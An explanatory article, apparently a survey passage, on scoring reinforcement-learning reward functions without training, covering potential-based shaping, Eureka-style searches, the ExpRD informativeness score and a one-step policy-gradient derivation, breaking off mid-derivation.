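# Scoring a reward function without running the learning algorithm

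## Rewards, learners and the cost of testing one on the other

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot controller or a game-playing program, learns a task by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a number called a reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring more reward over time. Its only guidance is the reward function, the rule that sets those numbers, which a person or another program has to write.

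Writing a good reward function is hard. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of the researchers and practitioners polled said they design rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% called their own rewards suboptimal. Each trial means training an agent on the reward and watching what it learns to do, which can take minutes or hours even in a fast simulator. This makes a surrogate score appealing, since it can be computed for a reward without training anything. Such a score stands in for a training run, so its worth depends on what the run would have measured.

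### A corridor with three cells

The standard model of the agent's world is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities $T(s' \mid s,a)$ for the next state given the current state and action, a reward $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of rewards, $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, and the agent tries to maximize its expected return. The learner is the agent's current policy together with the algorithm that updates it.

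As an example, a corridor has three cells, A, B and C, with a goal beyond C. The agent starts in A and can step right or left, but a step left from A leaves it in A. The true reward, which defines the task and is used to measure final performance, is 1 for the step from C into the goal and 0 for every other step. The episode ends when the agent reaches the goal. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. The target policy, which is the good policy that the learner should approach, is to step right every time.

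The value $V^\pi(s)$ of a state is the expected return from $s$ for an agent that follows $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return for an agent that first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. Their difference is the advantage,

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s),$$

which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average action in that state. The table works these out for the target policy and for a beginner that flips a coin at every step.

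| Cell | Value, always right | Value, coin flip | Advantage of stepping right, coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.81 | 0.43 | +0.04 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.52 | +0.14 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.74 | +0.26 |

Stepping right has a positive advantage in every cell, but the advantage is about six times as large in C as in A. Policy-gradient algorithms, a large family of learning methods, raise the probability of an action according to an estimate of its advantage. For the beginner in A, the advantage of stepping right is only 0.04, and noise in the estimate can easily exceed that.

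One more quantity matters for what follows. The $h$-step planning value counts only the first $h$ rewards after an action:

$$Q_h^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{h-1} \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\right],$$

where the agent follows $\pi$ after the first action. With $h = 1$ this is the immediate reward alone. Suppose the agent follows the target policy after its first step. In C, one reward is enough to tell right (1) from left (0). In A, right and left both have the value 0 at $h = 1$ and at $h = 2$. At $h = 3$ the step right is worth 0.81 and the step left still nothing. From $h = 4$ onwards the agent that first wasted a step also gets to the goal within the count, with 0.73, and the gap shrinks to 0.08. How well a reward separates good actions from bad ones therefore depends on how far ahead one looks.

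### Many rewards, one best policy

Stepping right is optimal under the true reward. It stays optimal if we double the reward or add a small penalty for every step to the left. In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze (2024) points out more generally that countless reward functions lead to the same optimal behaviour, and that the choice among them strongly affects how fast an agent learns it.

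In the corridor, a learner that has never received a nonzero reward has nothing to learn from and keeps choosing its moves by coin flip. In a corridor of $n$ cells, it needs $n(n+1)$ steps on average to reach the goal for the first time, which is 12 steps for three cells and 930 for thirty. With the fine in place, its first step left gives it a nonzero reward to learn from. Devidze uses "informativeness" for how much a reward helps a learner improve quickly, as distinct from which policy is optimal under it.

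The choice of reward can have an enormous effect on learning. In *Beyond Scripted Search*, Li, Tan and Wang (2026) trained simulated pairs of robot hands on ten tasks, such as stacking blocks and opening bottles. When the reward was the success indicator alone, the policies succeeded 1.4% of the time on average. With the best rewards that their search found, and the same training configuration, the figure was 91.8%. No reward could have a better optimum than the success indicator, because the policies were judged by that same indicator, but the learner did not get near that optimum within its training budget.

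Adding helpful terms to a reward is risky, though. Suppose a designer adds a bonus of 0.2 for every step from A to B to encourage the corridor agent. An agent that walks straight to the goal collects a return of $0.2 + 0.81 = 1.01$, while one that shuttles between A and B forever collects $0.2/(1-0.81) \approx 1.05$. So the optimal policy under the new reward never reaches the goal. Devidze retells a similar textbook case, in which a cleaning robot rewarded for collecting rubbish learns to make more of it.

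Potential-based shaping avoids this. The designer picks any function $\Phi$ of the state, the potential, and adds its discounted change to the reward:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Devidze credits Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) with the result that a policy that is optimal under $R'$ is also optimal under $R$. The proof uses a telescoping sum. Along any path the added terms sum to $-\Phi(s_0) + \gamma\Phi(s_1) - \gamma\Phi(s_1) + \gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \dots$, and everything cancels except $-\Phi(s_0)$, provided that $\Phi$ is bounded and is zero where an episode ends. Every policy's return from a given state therefore shifts by the same constant, so the ranking of policies does not change. An agent that moves back and forth between A and B loses the added reward for moving right when it moves left again.

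A natural potential is the optimal value function, here 0.81, 0.90 and 1.00 for the three cells and 0 for the goal. The shaped reward for stepping right is then 0 in every cell. For stepping left it is −0.08 in A, −0.17 in B and −0.19 in C. Now the immediate reward is higher for stepping right in every cell, so an agent that looks only one reward ahead ($h = 1$) behaves optimally.

Using the optimal values as the potential requires having already solved the task, and a cruder potential helps less. Shaping shifts $Q^\pi(s,a)$ and $V^\pi(s)$ by the same amount, $-\Phi(s)$, so it leaves every full-horizon advantage unchanged. A learner that could compute its advantages without error would therefore gain nothing from shaping. Real learners estimate advantages from a limited number of steps, and shaping speeds up learning by making that estimation easier.

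Shaping is one way to meet an invariance constraint, which ensures that a policy optimal under the candidate reward is also optimal under the true reward. The candidate reward is the one being scored, which the learner would train on. The constraint determines what a perfect learner would eventually learn, but not how long learning would take.

### Training as a measuring instrument

The direct way to score a candidate is to train on it. Write $L(\hat R)$ for the policy that the learning algorithm $L$ produces from the candidate reward $\hat R$, and $F$ for a measure of performance on the true task, such as the expected true return or a success rate. The outcome-based score of $\hat R$ is $F(L(\hat R))$, and reward design becomes the search for

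$$R^* = \arg\max_{\hat R}\; F\big(L(\hat R)\big).$$

This problem has two levels. On the inner level, the learner trains on $\hat R$ without access to $F$. On the outer level, the designer sees $F$ but can change only $\hat R$.

The formulation goes back to *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009) by Singh, Lewis and Barto, who took animals as their model. Evolution selects for reproductive success, but an animal feels hunger and curiosity, rewards that differ from that goal but still serve it. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues pose the same problem for a designer, who judges behaviour by an objective reward and must choose which reward to build into the agent. They describe earlier results as showing that a well-chosen reward can partly make up for an agent's limited computing resources. Sorg's dissertation *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011) is subtitled *Designing Effective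 Reward for Bounded Agents*. The word "bounded" matters because an agent that could plan perfectly would need no reward but the objective one. If the benefit of a different reward comes from the agent's limits, the best reward for one learner may not be the best for another.

*What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) describes the 2009 work as an exhaustive search over rewards. In 2010, Sorg, Lewis and Singh replaced the exhaustive search with a gradient method. *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards* (2022) points out that this method works only for agents that plan by searching ahead.

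Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, extended the idea to agents that learn. Their method adds a learned bonus, the intrinsic reward, to the task's own reward. Let $\theta$ stand for the parameters of the policy, $\eta$ for the parameters of the bonus, $J_\eta$ for the expected return with the bonus included and $J$ for the expected true return. The learner takes one step on the combined reward,

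$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha \nabla_\theta J_\eta(\theta),$$

and since $\theta'$ depends on $\eta$, the chain rule shows how a small change in the bonus would have changed the true performance after the step:

$$\nabla_\eta J(\theta') = \left(\frac{\partial \theta'}{\partial \eta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{\theta'} J(\theta').$$

The method moves $\eta$ in that direction and repeats. A single update therefore replaces a full training run on the inner level. A 2024 criterion approximates the effect of such an update without carrying it out. Zheng and colleagues tested the method on Atari games and simulated robots, comparing it with the same learners without the bonus. Devidze notes that it works only with policy-gradient learners and that it stalls when the true reward is extremely sparse, because it needs some nonzero true reward to adjust the bonus. The method's horizon is also short. *What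 Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* addresses this by optimising the reward for its effect over the learner's whole lifetime.

### Eureka and the price of a candidate

Another line of work has a language model write the reward as a short program, which people can read more easily than the network weights of a learned bonus, but it goes back to full training runs to judge the reward. Eureka is the best-known example. GPT-4 receives the source code of the simulated environment and a description of the task, and writes 16 candidate rewards. The system trains a policy on each, picks the best reward, and sends it back to GPT-4 with a summary of the training. GPT-4 then writes 16 variations of that reward.

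Ma and colleagues ran five such rounds per search and five independent searches per environment. That makes 400 candidates per environment, or 11,600 across all 29 environments, minus those whose code crashed. They then trained on each final reward five more times to get the reported results. The approach depends on a simulator that runs on graphics processors and makes policy learning up to a thousand times faster. With this much computation, Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of the tasks.

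Two of the paper's side results matter for scoring a reward without training on it. When the researchers gave the language model only the overall task score, and withheld how each reward component changed during training, the average normalised score on one of the two task suites fell by 28.6%. A training run evidently provides useful information beyond the task score, which a surrogate that replaces only that score would lose. The researchers also found that most of Eureka's good rewards correlated only weakly with the human-written ones, and that a few with negative correlations performed much better than the human-written ones. Similarity to a human-written reward is therefore a doubtful guide to how well a candidate will work in training.

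Li and colleagues report that the average time to train and evaluate one candidate on their four-GPU machine ranged from 9 minutes for a single traffic junction to 134 minutes for a two-handed task with a kettle. Their searches on these tasks try 128 candidates, which would take about 19 hours for the junction and 286 hours for the kettle if run one after another.

### How newer systems save on training

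Several successors still do a full training run for each candidate reward but try to need fewer candidates. REvolve (2025) keeps a population of rewards and breeds new ones from those selected by score, while RF-Agent (2026) arranges the candidates in a search tree and expands the promising branches. Li and colleagues found that such fixed schemes waste many runs. In tree searches over seven tasks, 77% of 684 candidates neither improved on the best reward so far nor appeared in any later prompt, so training on them did not help the search. Their own system lets a language-model agent read the complete record, including failures, before it writes the next batch. On the ten two-handed tasks, it did better after 64 candidates than any rival did after 128. It also reads about 177,000 tokens per candidate, compared with about 3,900 for Eureka, so it is worthwhile only where training takes a lot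 of compute. On traffic control, where the environment gives feedback at every step, all the methods achieved nearly the same results.

Another way to reduce computation is to shorten the training runs. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, train 20 or 40 candidates per search and can start each new policy from the best checkpoint of the previous round. LaRes (2026) keeps one store of past experience for all candidates and recomputes its rewards whenever a new candidate arrives. ORSO, a method for limited budgets, gives more training to the candidates that have performed well so far. Simply trying fewer candidates saves training but hurts results. In a test on two hard tasks, Lee and colleagues saw the success rate rise from 0.20 with one candidate per round to 1.0 with eight. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward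 function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, reached a similar view with their own system, which doesn't require the designer to supply a performance metric but still trains on the candidates. They report that the average candidate fails and that only repeated runs find the good ones.

Rejecting candidate rewards before any training saves the most computation. CARD (2025) checks its candidates against preferences between trajectories, then fully trains those that pass. *EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026), which designs rewards for robots that have to cross a crowd, goes further by screening candidates in two stages before training full policies. The first stage uses a stored set of 100 scenarios with ten recorded trajectories each. A simple rule ranks the trajectories at every moment by success, then progress, then collisions. The candidate reward also ranks them, by the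 reward accumulated so far. The candidate's score is the average Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which measures how well their orders agree on a scale from −1 to 1. This stage takes minutes of CPU time. The second stage trains small stand-in policies for 8,000 steps, and the third trains full policies for ten million steps each. With eight candidates and three rounds, that makes 24 full runs.

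With randomised pedestrians, agents trained on the hand-written reward reached the goal in 89.4% of episodes. Rewards from the first stage alone raised this to 90.1%, the second stage to 92.9% and the third to 93.2%. (Eureka's rewards gave 86.7%, less than the hand-written one.) The reported spread is about 0.6 points on each figure, so screening without training added little by itself, and most of the gain came with the low-compute training in the second stage. Zhao and colleagues argue that the early stages predict the late ones because the distributions of performance look alike across stages. This is weak support, because two stages can have the same distribution but rank the candidates completely differently, and a filter has to pick the right candidates.

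### What a bad result can mean

The training run, treated so far as the gold standard, is a less reliable test of a reward than it looks. If a candidate ends with a success rate of 0.2, the reward may be poor. It may also be a decent reward that suits a different learning algorithm, or the same algorithm with a smaller step size, or the low score may be due to chance. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the same reward can perform very differently under the same algorithm when the settings change. Their experiments used settings that other people had tuned to make the human-written rewards work. This makes Eureka's wins over those rewards more impressive, but it also means that the search favoured candidates that happen to work well with those settings.

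Picking the reward with the highest score favors lucky training runs. Li and colleagues trained each candidate once, all with the same random seed. If 128 candidates were equally good and their scores differed only by normally distributed noise, the best score would still be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. The success rates in their main comparison are the best scores found during the search, so they probably overstate every method's performance somewhat. Li and colleagues retrained the winning rewards with five other seeds to draw learning curves. This is a sensible check on the winners, but it can't recover a good reward that the search dropped after one unlucky run. Starting from an old checkpoint makes scores even harder to interpret, because part of the policy's skill then comes from an earlier reward.

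The remedy is to train every candidate with several seeds and several settings, but five seeds and three step sizes would turn 128 runs into 1,920. A surrogate score does not depend on the luck of a training run. However, unless its formula includes something about the learner, it cannot show that a reward suits one algorithm and not another.

The outer level can also be wrong. In one of Lee and colleagues' tasks, a humanoid robot had to push a package to a target with its hands. By the second round of the search the success rate was perfect, but a vision-language model given the videos rated the behaviour's agreement with the instruction at only 0.30. The robot was leaning on the box with its torso. The training had worked and the score was accurate, but the success test left out part of what the designers wanted. A surrogate score designed to predict the same test will leave it out too.

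### The next update, the speed and the end point

"The effect of a reward on learning" can mean at least three things. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected return of a policy under the true reward. One effect is the gain from the next update, $J(\pi') - J(\pi)$, where $\pi'$ is the policy after a single update on the candidate reward. Another is the speed of learning, measured by the number of updates or environment steps the learner needs before $J$ passes a chosen level. A third is the quality of the final policy, which is the value of $J$ when training on the candidate ends.

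The corridor with the 0.2 bonus shows that a reward can improve the next update and still lead to a bad final policy. For the coin-flipping beginner, the advantage of stepping right under this reward is about 0.08 in A, 0.02 in B and 0.18 in C. Since all three are positive, the first update pushes the learner to the right in every cell and its true performance improves. A score that predicts the next update would therefore rate this reward favorably. But once the learner steps right reliably in A, going back from B to collect the bonus again becomes the better choice, and a learner that trains to the end shuttles between the two cells with a true return of zero. Potential-based shaping, by contrast, doesn't change the final policy, and it doesn't change the next update either if the learner's advantages are exact. Any benefit it has for a real learner comes through the speed of learning.

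Published outcome-based scores do not separate the three cleanly. Zheng and colleagues adjust their bonus for its effect on the next update. Li and colleagues take the best policy that appears within a fixed training budget, and Ma and colleagues take the highest of ten checkpoints and average it over five runs. A maximum within a budget mixes speed with end point, because training with a slow reward ends before the learner gets to where that reward leads. It also leaves out any decline after the peak. If one of the ten checkpoints recorded the corridor learner before it discovered the loop, the 0.2 bonus would look like an excellent reward.

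## A fixed score from action gaps at several planning horizons

A reward that separates good actions from bad ones at short horizons, as the corridor's true reward does in C but not in A, should be easier to learn from. This suggests scoring a reward for speed of learning, without training anything, by measuring how clearly it separates the actions at each of several planning horizons. *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues, 2021) gives a formula for this. The formula is part of the paper's ExpRD framework, in which a teacher who knows how to solve the task designs a reward for a learner who does not.

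### The optimality gap

Let $\pi^*$ be the target policy, here an optimal policy for the true reward. Suppose an agent in state $s$ takes some other action $a$ once and then follows $\pi^*$. The $h$-step optimality gap is the planning value that this mistake costs under the candidate reward $\hat R$:

$$\delta_h(s,a) = Q_h^{\pi^*}\big(s,\pi^*(s)\big) - Q_h^{\pi^*}(s,a).$$

The paper numbers the immediate reward as horizon 0, so its horizons are one lower than those here. If the gap is positive, an agent that looks $h$ rewards ahead can see that the target action is better. If the gap is zero, the agent cannot tell the two actions apart, and if it is negative, the agent picks the wrong one.

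How large the gap should be depends on how serious the mistake is. The true cost of the mistake is the full-horizon gap under the true reward, $\bar\delta(s,a) = V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)$, which is the advantage of $a$ under the target policy with its sign reversed. Devidze and colleagues compare the two gaps with a negated hinge function,

$$\ell\big(\delta_h(s,a)\big) = -\max\big(0,\; \bar\delta(s,a) - \delta_h(s,a)\big),$$

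which is zero if the gap at horizon $h$ is at least the true cost, and otherwise equals minus the shortfall. The score adds these terms over a chosen set of horizons $\mathcal H$, all states, and all actions that are not optimal:

$$I(\hat R) = \sum_{h \in \mathcal H}\;\sum_{s}\;\sum_{a \text{ not optimal in } s} \ell\big(\delta_h(s,a)\big).$$

The score can never exceed 0. It reaches 0 when every mistake looks at least as costly as it really is, at every chosen horizon. (The full formula also sums over several optimal policies, but the experiments use only one.)

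Each planning value follows from the one for the next shorter horizon, starting from the immediate reward:

$$Q_h^{\pi^*}(s,a) = \hat R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, Q_{h-1}^{\pi^*}\big(s',\pi^*(s')\big).$$

For a small task this amounts to a few passes over a table of states and actions.

### Three states in a row

A small example, which is not from the paper, shows the arithmetic. Three states lie in a row. The action "right" moves the agent to the next state and "stay" does nothing. In state 3, "right" gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. All other rewards are zero and the discount factor is 0.9. The optimal values are 8.1, 9 and 10, and staying for one step reduces each by a tenth, so the true losses are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The table gives the gaps under the true reward.

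| State | True cost of staying | Gap at $h=1$ | Gap at $h=2$ | Gap at $h=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 8.1 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| **Score** | | **−1.71** | **−0.81** | **0** |

At $h=1$ the actions differ in value only in state 3, so states 1 and 2 contribute their full penalties, −0.81 and −0.9. At $h=2$ the reward is within the planning horizon from state 2, so only state 1 contributes a penalty, again −0.81. At $h=3$ no state does. The true reward function's total score over the three horizons is −2.52.

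As in the corridor, adding potential-based shaping with the optimal values as the potential makes the reward 0 for stepping right in every state, and −0.81, −0.9 and −1 for staying. The immediate reward already shows exactly how much return each mistake loses, and the score is 0 at each horizon.

This holds in general. With the optimal values as the potential, the expected shaped reward for an action is

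$$\bar R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,V^*(s') - V^*(s) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s) = -\bar\delta(s,a),$$

where $\bar R$ is the true reward. For an optimal action this is zero. After a mistake the agent returns to the target policy, so all its later rewards are zero in expectation and the gap equals $\bar\delta(s,a)$ at every horizon. Every term of the score is then zero, and no reward can do better.

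The cap in the hinge function prevents one very large gap from making up for several missing ones. Without it, each term would be $\delta_h - \bar\delta$. In the example, the true reward would then score +7.29 at each of the three horizons, because the single reward of 10 outweighs the states where the agent sees nothing. The shaped reward would still score 0. The uncapped formula would therefore rank the sparse true reward above the shaped reward, which makes the task trivial.

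### Why the score needs an invariance constraint

A high score does not guarantee that the learner ends up with a good policy. In the corridor with a bonus of 0.2 for every step from A to B, the reward with the bonus leads to endless shuttling, yet it scores higher than the true reward over horizons 1 to 3 (−0.23 compared with −0.33). The problem appears only at $h=4$, where an agent in B that steps left, collects the bonus again and then walks to the goal gets 0.909 within four rewards, compared with 0.90 for going straight to the goal.

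Adding the fourth horizon would catch this particular loop, but Devidze and colleagues do not rely on the choice of horizons. They require that in every state, under the candidate reward and at the full horizon, the target action beats each truly non-optimal action by at least the smallest true cost in that state:

$$\hat Q^{\pi^*}\big(s,\pi^*(s)\big) \;\ge\; \hat Q^{\pi^*}(s,a) + \min_{b \text{ not optimal in } s} \bar\delta(s,b).$$

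Where each state has a single best action, this condition makes the target policy the only optimal policy under the candidate. The condition is weaker than the guarantee of potential-based shaping, because a candidate may drop some optimal policies as long as it adds no bad ones. The true reward always meets the condition, so the design problem always has a solution.

Since the constraint determines the end point of learning, the score only has to predict its speed. Neither gives specific information about the next update.

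### Informative rewards and sparse rewards

Shaping with the optimal values satisfies the constraint and attains the maximum score, but it gives almost every state a nonzero reward, which people find hard to read. Devidze and colleagues want rewards that a person can understand, for instance because the learner is a student in an educational game, or because an engineer has to check the reward for errors or tampering. They use sparseness as a stand-in for readability, allowing at most $B$ states besides the goal states to carry a nonzero reward.

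This limit forces a trade-off. In the three-state example, suppose the teacher may reward only one state besides state 3. A reward of 0.9 for stepping right in state 2 repairs every gap except the one in state 1 at $h=1$ and raises the total from −2.52 to −0.81. A penalty of 0.81 for staying in state 1 leaves only the gap in state 2 at $h=1$, for a total of −0.90. State 2 is therefore the better choice under the score. Reaching 0 would take rewards in both states.

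In larger tasks a computer makes this choice. For a fixed set of states, finding the best reward values is a concave optimisation problem with linear constraints, because each gap is a weighted sum of reward values and the hinge function is concave. Standard software solves such problems reliably. Choosing the states is harder, so ExpRD uses a greedy method that repeatedly adds the state that raises the score most. Devidze and colleagues prove that, under some technical assumptions, this method achieves at least a certain fraction of the best possible improvement in a slightly modified version of the score.

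### Eight rewards in a grid of four rooms

The first test, called Room, is a grid of 49 cells divided into four rooms. The agent has to reach the top-right corner and then move right, which earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode. One time in ten, the environment carries out a different action from the one the agent chose. The learner uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated action values and corrects it after every step. Episodes last at most 50 steps, the discount factor is 0.95, and the results are averages over 40 runs.

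Devidze's dissertation, which includes the 2021 work, compares eight rewards. The hand-written one keeps the goal reward and gives +1 for a best action and −1 for any other in five cells (the four doorways and the centre of one room). One ExpRD reward uses the same five cells, and three others use cells selected by ExpRD with a budget of 3, 5 or 49. Two more rewards come from shaping, one with the true optimal values as its potential and the other with the optimal values of the hand-written reward. The table lists the rewards by score, with the number of episodes the learner needed to reach 25% and 95% of the total expected reward.

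| Reward | Rewarded cells | Score | Episodes to 25% | Episodes to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | −0.1557 | 1,688 | 20,570 |
| Hand-written | 6 | −0.1122 | 1,010 | never |
| ExpRD, same five cells | 6 | −0.1070 | 49 | 14,252 |
| ExpRD, budget 3 | 4 | −0.0842 | 177 | 1,514 |
| Shaping, hand-written values | 49 | −0.0797 | 35 | 146 |
| ExpRD, budget 5 | 6 | −0.0709 | 37 | 822 |
| ExpRD, budget 49 | 49 | 0.0000 | 9 | 90 |
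| Shaping, true optimal values | 49 | 0.0000 | 3 | 15 |

These scores come from a variant of the formula that averages over states and over horizons of 2, 5, 9, 17 and 33. In each state it counts only the wrong action with the smallest shortfall, so a reward can score well in a state by exposing a single mistake.

With sparse rewards on three cells it selected, ExpRD cut the episodes needed to reach 95% from 20,570 to 1,514, and with five cells it cut them to 822. The greedy method found the doorways by itself. The hand-written reward, which did not have to meet the constraint, scored better than the true reward and almost the same as the ExpRD reward with the same five cells, but the learner settled on a bad policy and never reached 75%. Somewhere in the grid, a policy that is optimal under the hand-written reward takes an action worth 4.8 less than the best one, in a task with a reward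 of 10.

### Does a higher score mean faster learning?

Among the seven rewards that satisfy the constraint, ranking by score gives nearly the same order as ranking by episodes to 95%, with a Spearman correlation of about 0.95. Devidze concludes that the score is a useful indicator of convergence, which is a fair summary of this table.

The exceptions are large, though. Shaping with the hand-written values scores below ExpRD with a budget of 5 but reaches 95% in 146 episodes, compared with 822 for ExpRD. This may be because the shaped reward covers every cell and Q-learning updates its table after every reward. The shortest horizon in the experiments was 2, so the score did not measure what can be learned from the immediate reward alone.

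The two rewards at the top both score exactly 0, but the learner needed six times as many episodes with one as with the other. The hinge function cannot separate them because it ignores everything beyond the true cost. The smallest full-horizon gap between the target action and a mistake is 1.51 under the slower reward and 0.0009 under the faster one, so bigger gaps did not help here. The learner's starting values may have helped instead. With optimal-value shaping, the correct value of every optimal action is 0, so if the table starts at zero, as is common, the learner only has to learn the values of the wrong actions.

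The ranking also depends on where along the learning curve one measures. The ExpRD reward with the same five cells as the hand-written one reached 25% in 49 episodes, while the higher-scoring reward with a budget of 3 needed 177. To reach 95%, the first needed 14,252 episodes and the second 1,514. Because a learner can start quickly and then stall, a single score cannot predict both early and late progress.

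A bigger problem is that five of the seven rewards in the table are not independent of the score. ExpRD produced four of them by maximising the score within a budget, and the fifth provably attains the maximum. The other two are the true reward and the one shaped with hand-written values, and the score places the second of these out of order. The experiment is good evidence that maximising the score under the constraint produces rewards that speed up learning, but much weaker evidence that the score would correctly rank a batch of rewards from another source, such as the 16 candidates that a language model writes in one round of Eureka.

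Devidze also varied the formula. Six versions changed how the terms combine over actions, whether the true cost was specific to an action or to a state, and whether a linear or an exponential function replaced the hinge. Other runs replaced the five horizons with every horizon from 2 to 21, or only those from 11 to 21. The resulting rewards still sped up learning, so a designer need not worry much about the exact settings. But the linear version is the one that ranks the true reward above the shaped one in the three-state example. A formula can evidently lead an optimiser to a good reward and still rank a given pair wrongly, so success in design is weak evidence of which version best predicts learning.

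### A key and a goal on a line

In the second test, LineK, the agent moves along a line from 0 to 1, picks up a key between 0.1 and 0.2, and carries it to a goal between 0.9 and 1, where a step to the right gives a reward of 10. The task has too many states for a table, so Devidze and colleagues divide the line into 20 cells, which makes 40 states because the agent can be in each cell with or without the key. They design the reward for this simplified task and then give every point on the line the reward of its cell.

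The Q-learner, which divided the line more finely into 100 cells, learned nothing useful from the true reward. Shaping and ExpRD both improved learning substantially, and ExpRD did so with only five rewarded cells besides the goal. It placed a large reward on picking up the key without being given that subgoal. The improvement persisted with 200 cells and was slightly weaker for a neural network that received the exact position and learned by a policy-gradient method.

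This is encouraging for larger tasks because the reward helped learners that represent the world differently from the designer. But the invariance constraint holds only for the simplified task. The proof that extends it to the original task requires points in the same cell to behave almost alike. In LineK the cells are 0.05 wide and a move covers about 0.075, so two points at opposite ends of a cell usually land in different cells after the same move. The LineK results also don't show whether the score ranks rewards correctly, because they include learning curves but no scores.

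### What the teacher must know, and what the score leaves out

The formula uses the optimal policy twice, in the planning values and in the true loss from each mistake, so computing the score requires having already solved the task. A teacher who has done so can still use the method to guide a student or a second agent, but it can't be used when the reward is supposed to help find the first good policy. Devidze notes that approximate action values can replace exact ones in the constraint. The experiments in Room used exact values, so they do not show how much error the method tolerates.

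The score is also the same for every learner. It counts all states equally, including those that a particular learner never visits or already handles well. It also assumes that after one mistake the agent follows the target policy, which a beginner does not do. At $h=3$, the true reward gives state 1 of the three-state example a gap of 8.1, but only for an agent that steps right in states 2 and 3.

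A learner might already step right in those two states but still stay in state 1, and look only one reward ahead. The 0.9 for stepping right in state 2 does not help this learner, because both actions in state 1 still give an immediate reward of zero. The penalty for staying in state 1 would correct it at once, yet the reward function with that penalty has the lower score, −0.90 against −0.81. Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2024), in *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, criticise the earlier criterion for this and replace it with one that takes the learner's current policy into account.

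## Deriving a score from one policy-gradient step

Devidze and colleagues (2024) start from an expression for the learner's performance after one update on the candidate reward, then approximate it with a formula that requires no update. The resulting score predicts the gain from the next update, not the speed of learning or the final policy.

### The performance after one update

Let $\pi^*$ again be the target policy. It is usually optimal for the true reward, but the derivation also works for one that is merely good. Let $A^*(s,a)$ be its advantage under the true reward, which for an optimal target is the true cost $\bar\delta(s,a)$ with the sign reversed. Let $d^*(s)$ be the discounted share of its time that the target policy spends in state $s$. The paper measures a learner with policy $\pi_\theta$ by

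$$M(\theta) = \sum_s d^*(s) \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, A^*(s,a).$$

The target policy performs the task until a random moment, when the learner picks one action, and then the target policy takes over again. $M$ is the average gain or loss from that one action. If the target policy is optimal, $M$ is never positive, and it reaches 0 when the learner makes no mistakes in the states that the target visits.

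The learner takes one step of the simplest policy-gradient method:

$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha \sum_s d^{\pi}(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\; \hat Q_h^{\pi}(s,a).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $\pi$ is the learner's current policy and $d^\pi(s)$ is the share of time the learner spends in $s$. The planning value $\hat Q_h^\pi$ counts $h$ rewards under the candidate. Unlike in the 2021 score, the learner also chooses the actions after the first.

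The ideal score of the candidate would be $M(\theta')$, but computing it takes a separate update for each candidate.

### From the chain rule to a formula

Let $\phi$ stand for the parameters of the candidate reward, for instance one number for each action in each state. The new policy parameters $\theta'$ depend on $\phi$, and $M$ depends on $\theta'$, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\phi M(\theta') = \left(\frac{\partial \theta'}{\partial \phi}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla M(\theta').$$

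Zheng and colleagues used the same rule to adjust their learned bonus. The second factor depends on the new policy, so computing it requires performing the update first. Devidze and colleagues replace it with $\nabla M(\theta)$, the gradient at the old policy. They assume that the gradient changes smoothly, so that the two gradients differ by at most a constant times the length of the step. Both that length and $\partial\theta'/\partial\phi$ are proportional to $\alpha$, so the replacement causes an error of order $\alpha^2$, which is negligible only for small steps.

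The rest of the derivation needs a specific kind of policy. A tabular softmax policy has one parameter $\theta(s,a)$ for every action in every state, and chooses $a$ with probability

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp \theta(s,a)}{\sum_b \exp \theta(s,b)}.$$

Raising $\theta(s,b)$ makes action $b$ more likely and all the other actions in $s$ less likely. Differentiating the logarithm gives

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\partial \theta(s,b)} = \mathbf 1\{a=b\} - \pi_\theta(b \mid s),$$

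where $\mathbf 1\{a=b\}$ is 1 if the two actions are the same and 0 otherwise. Inserting this into the update, we get for each parameter

$$\theta'(s,b) - \theta(s,b) = \alpha\, d^\pi(s)\, \pi(b \mid s)\, \Big(\hat Q_h^\pi(s,b) - \hat V_h^\pi(s)\Big) = \alpha\, d^\pi(s)\, \pi(b \mid s)\, \hat A_h^\pi(s,b).$$

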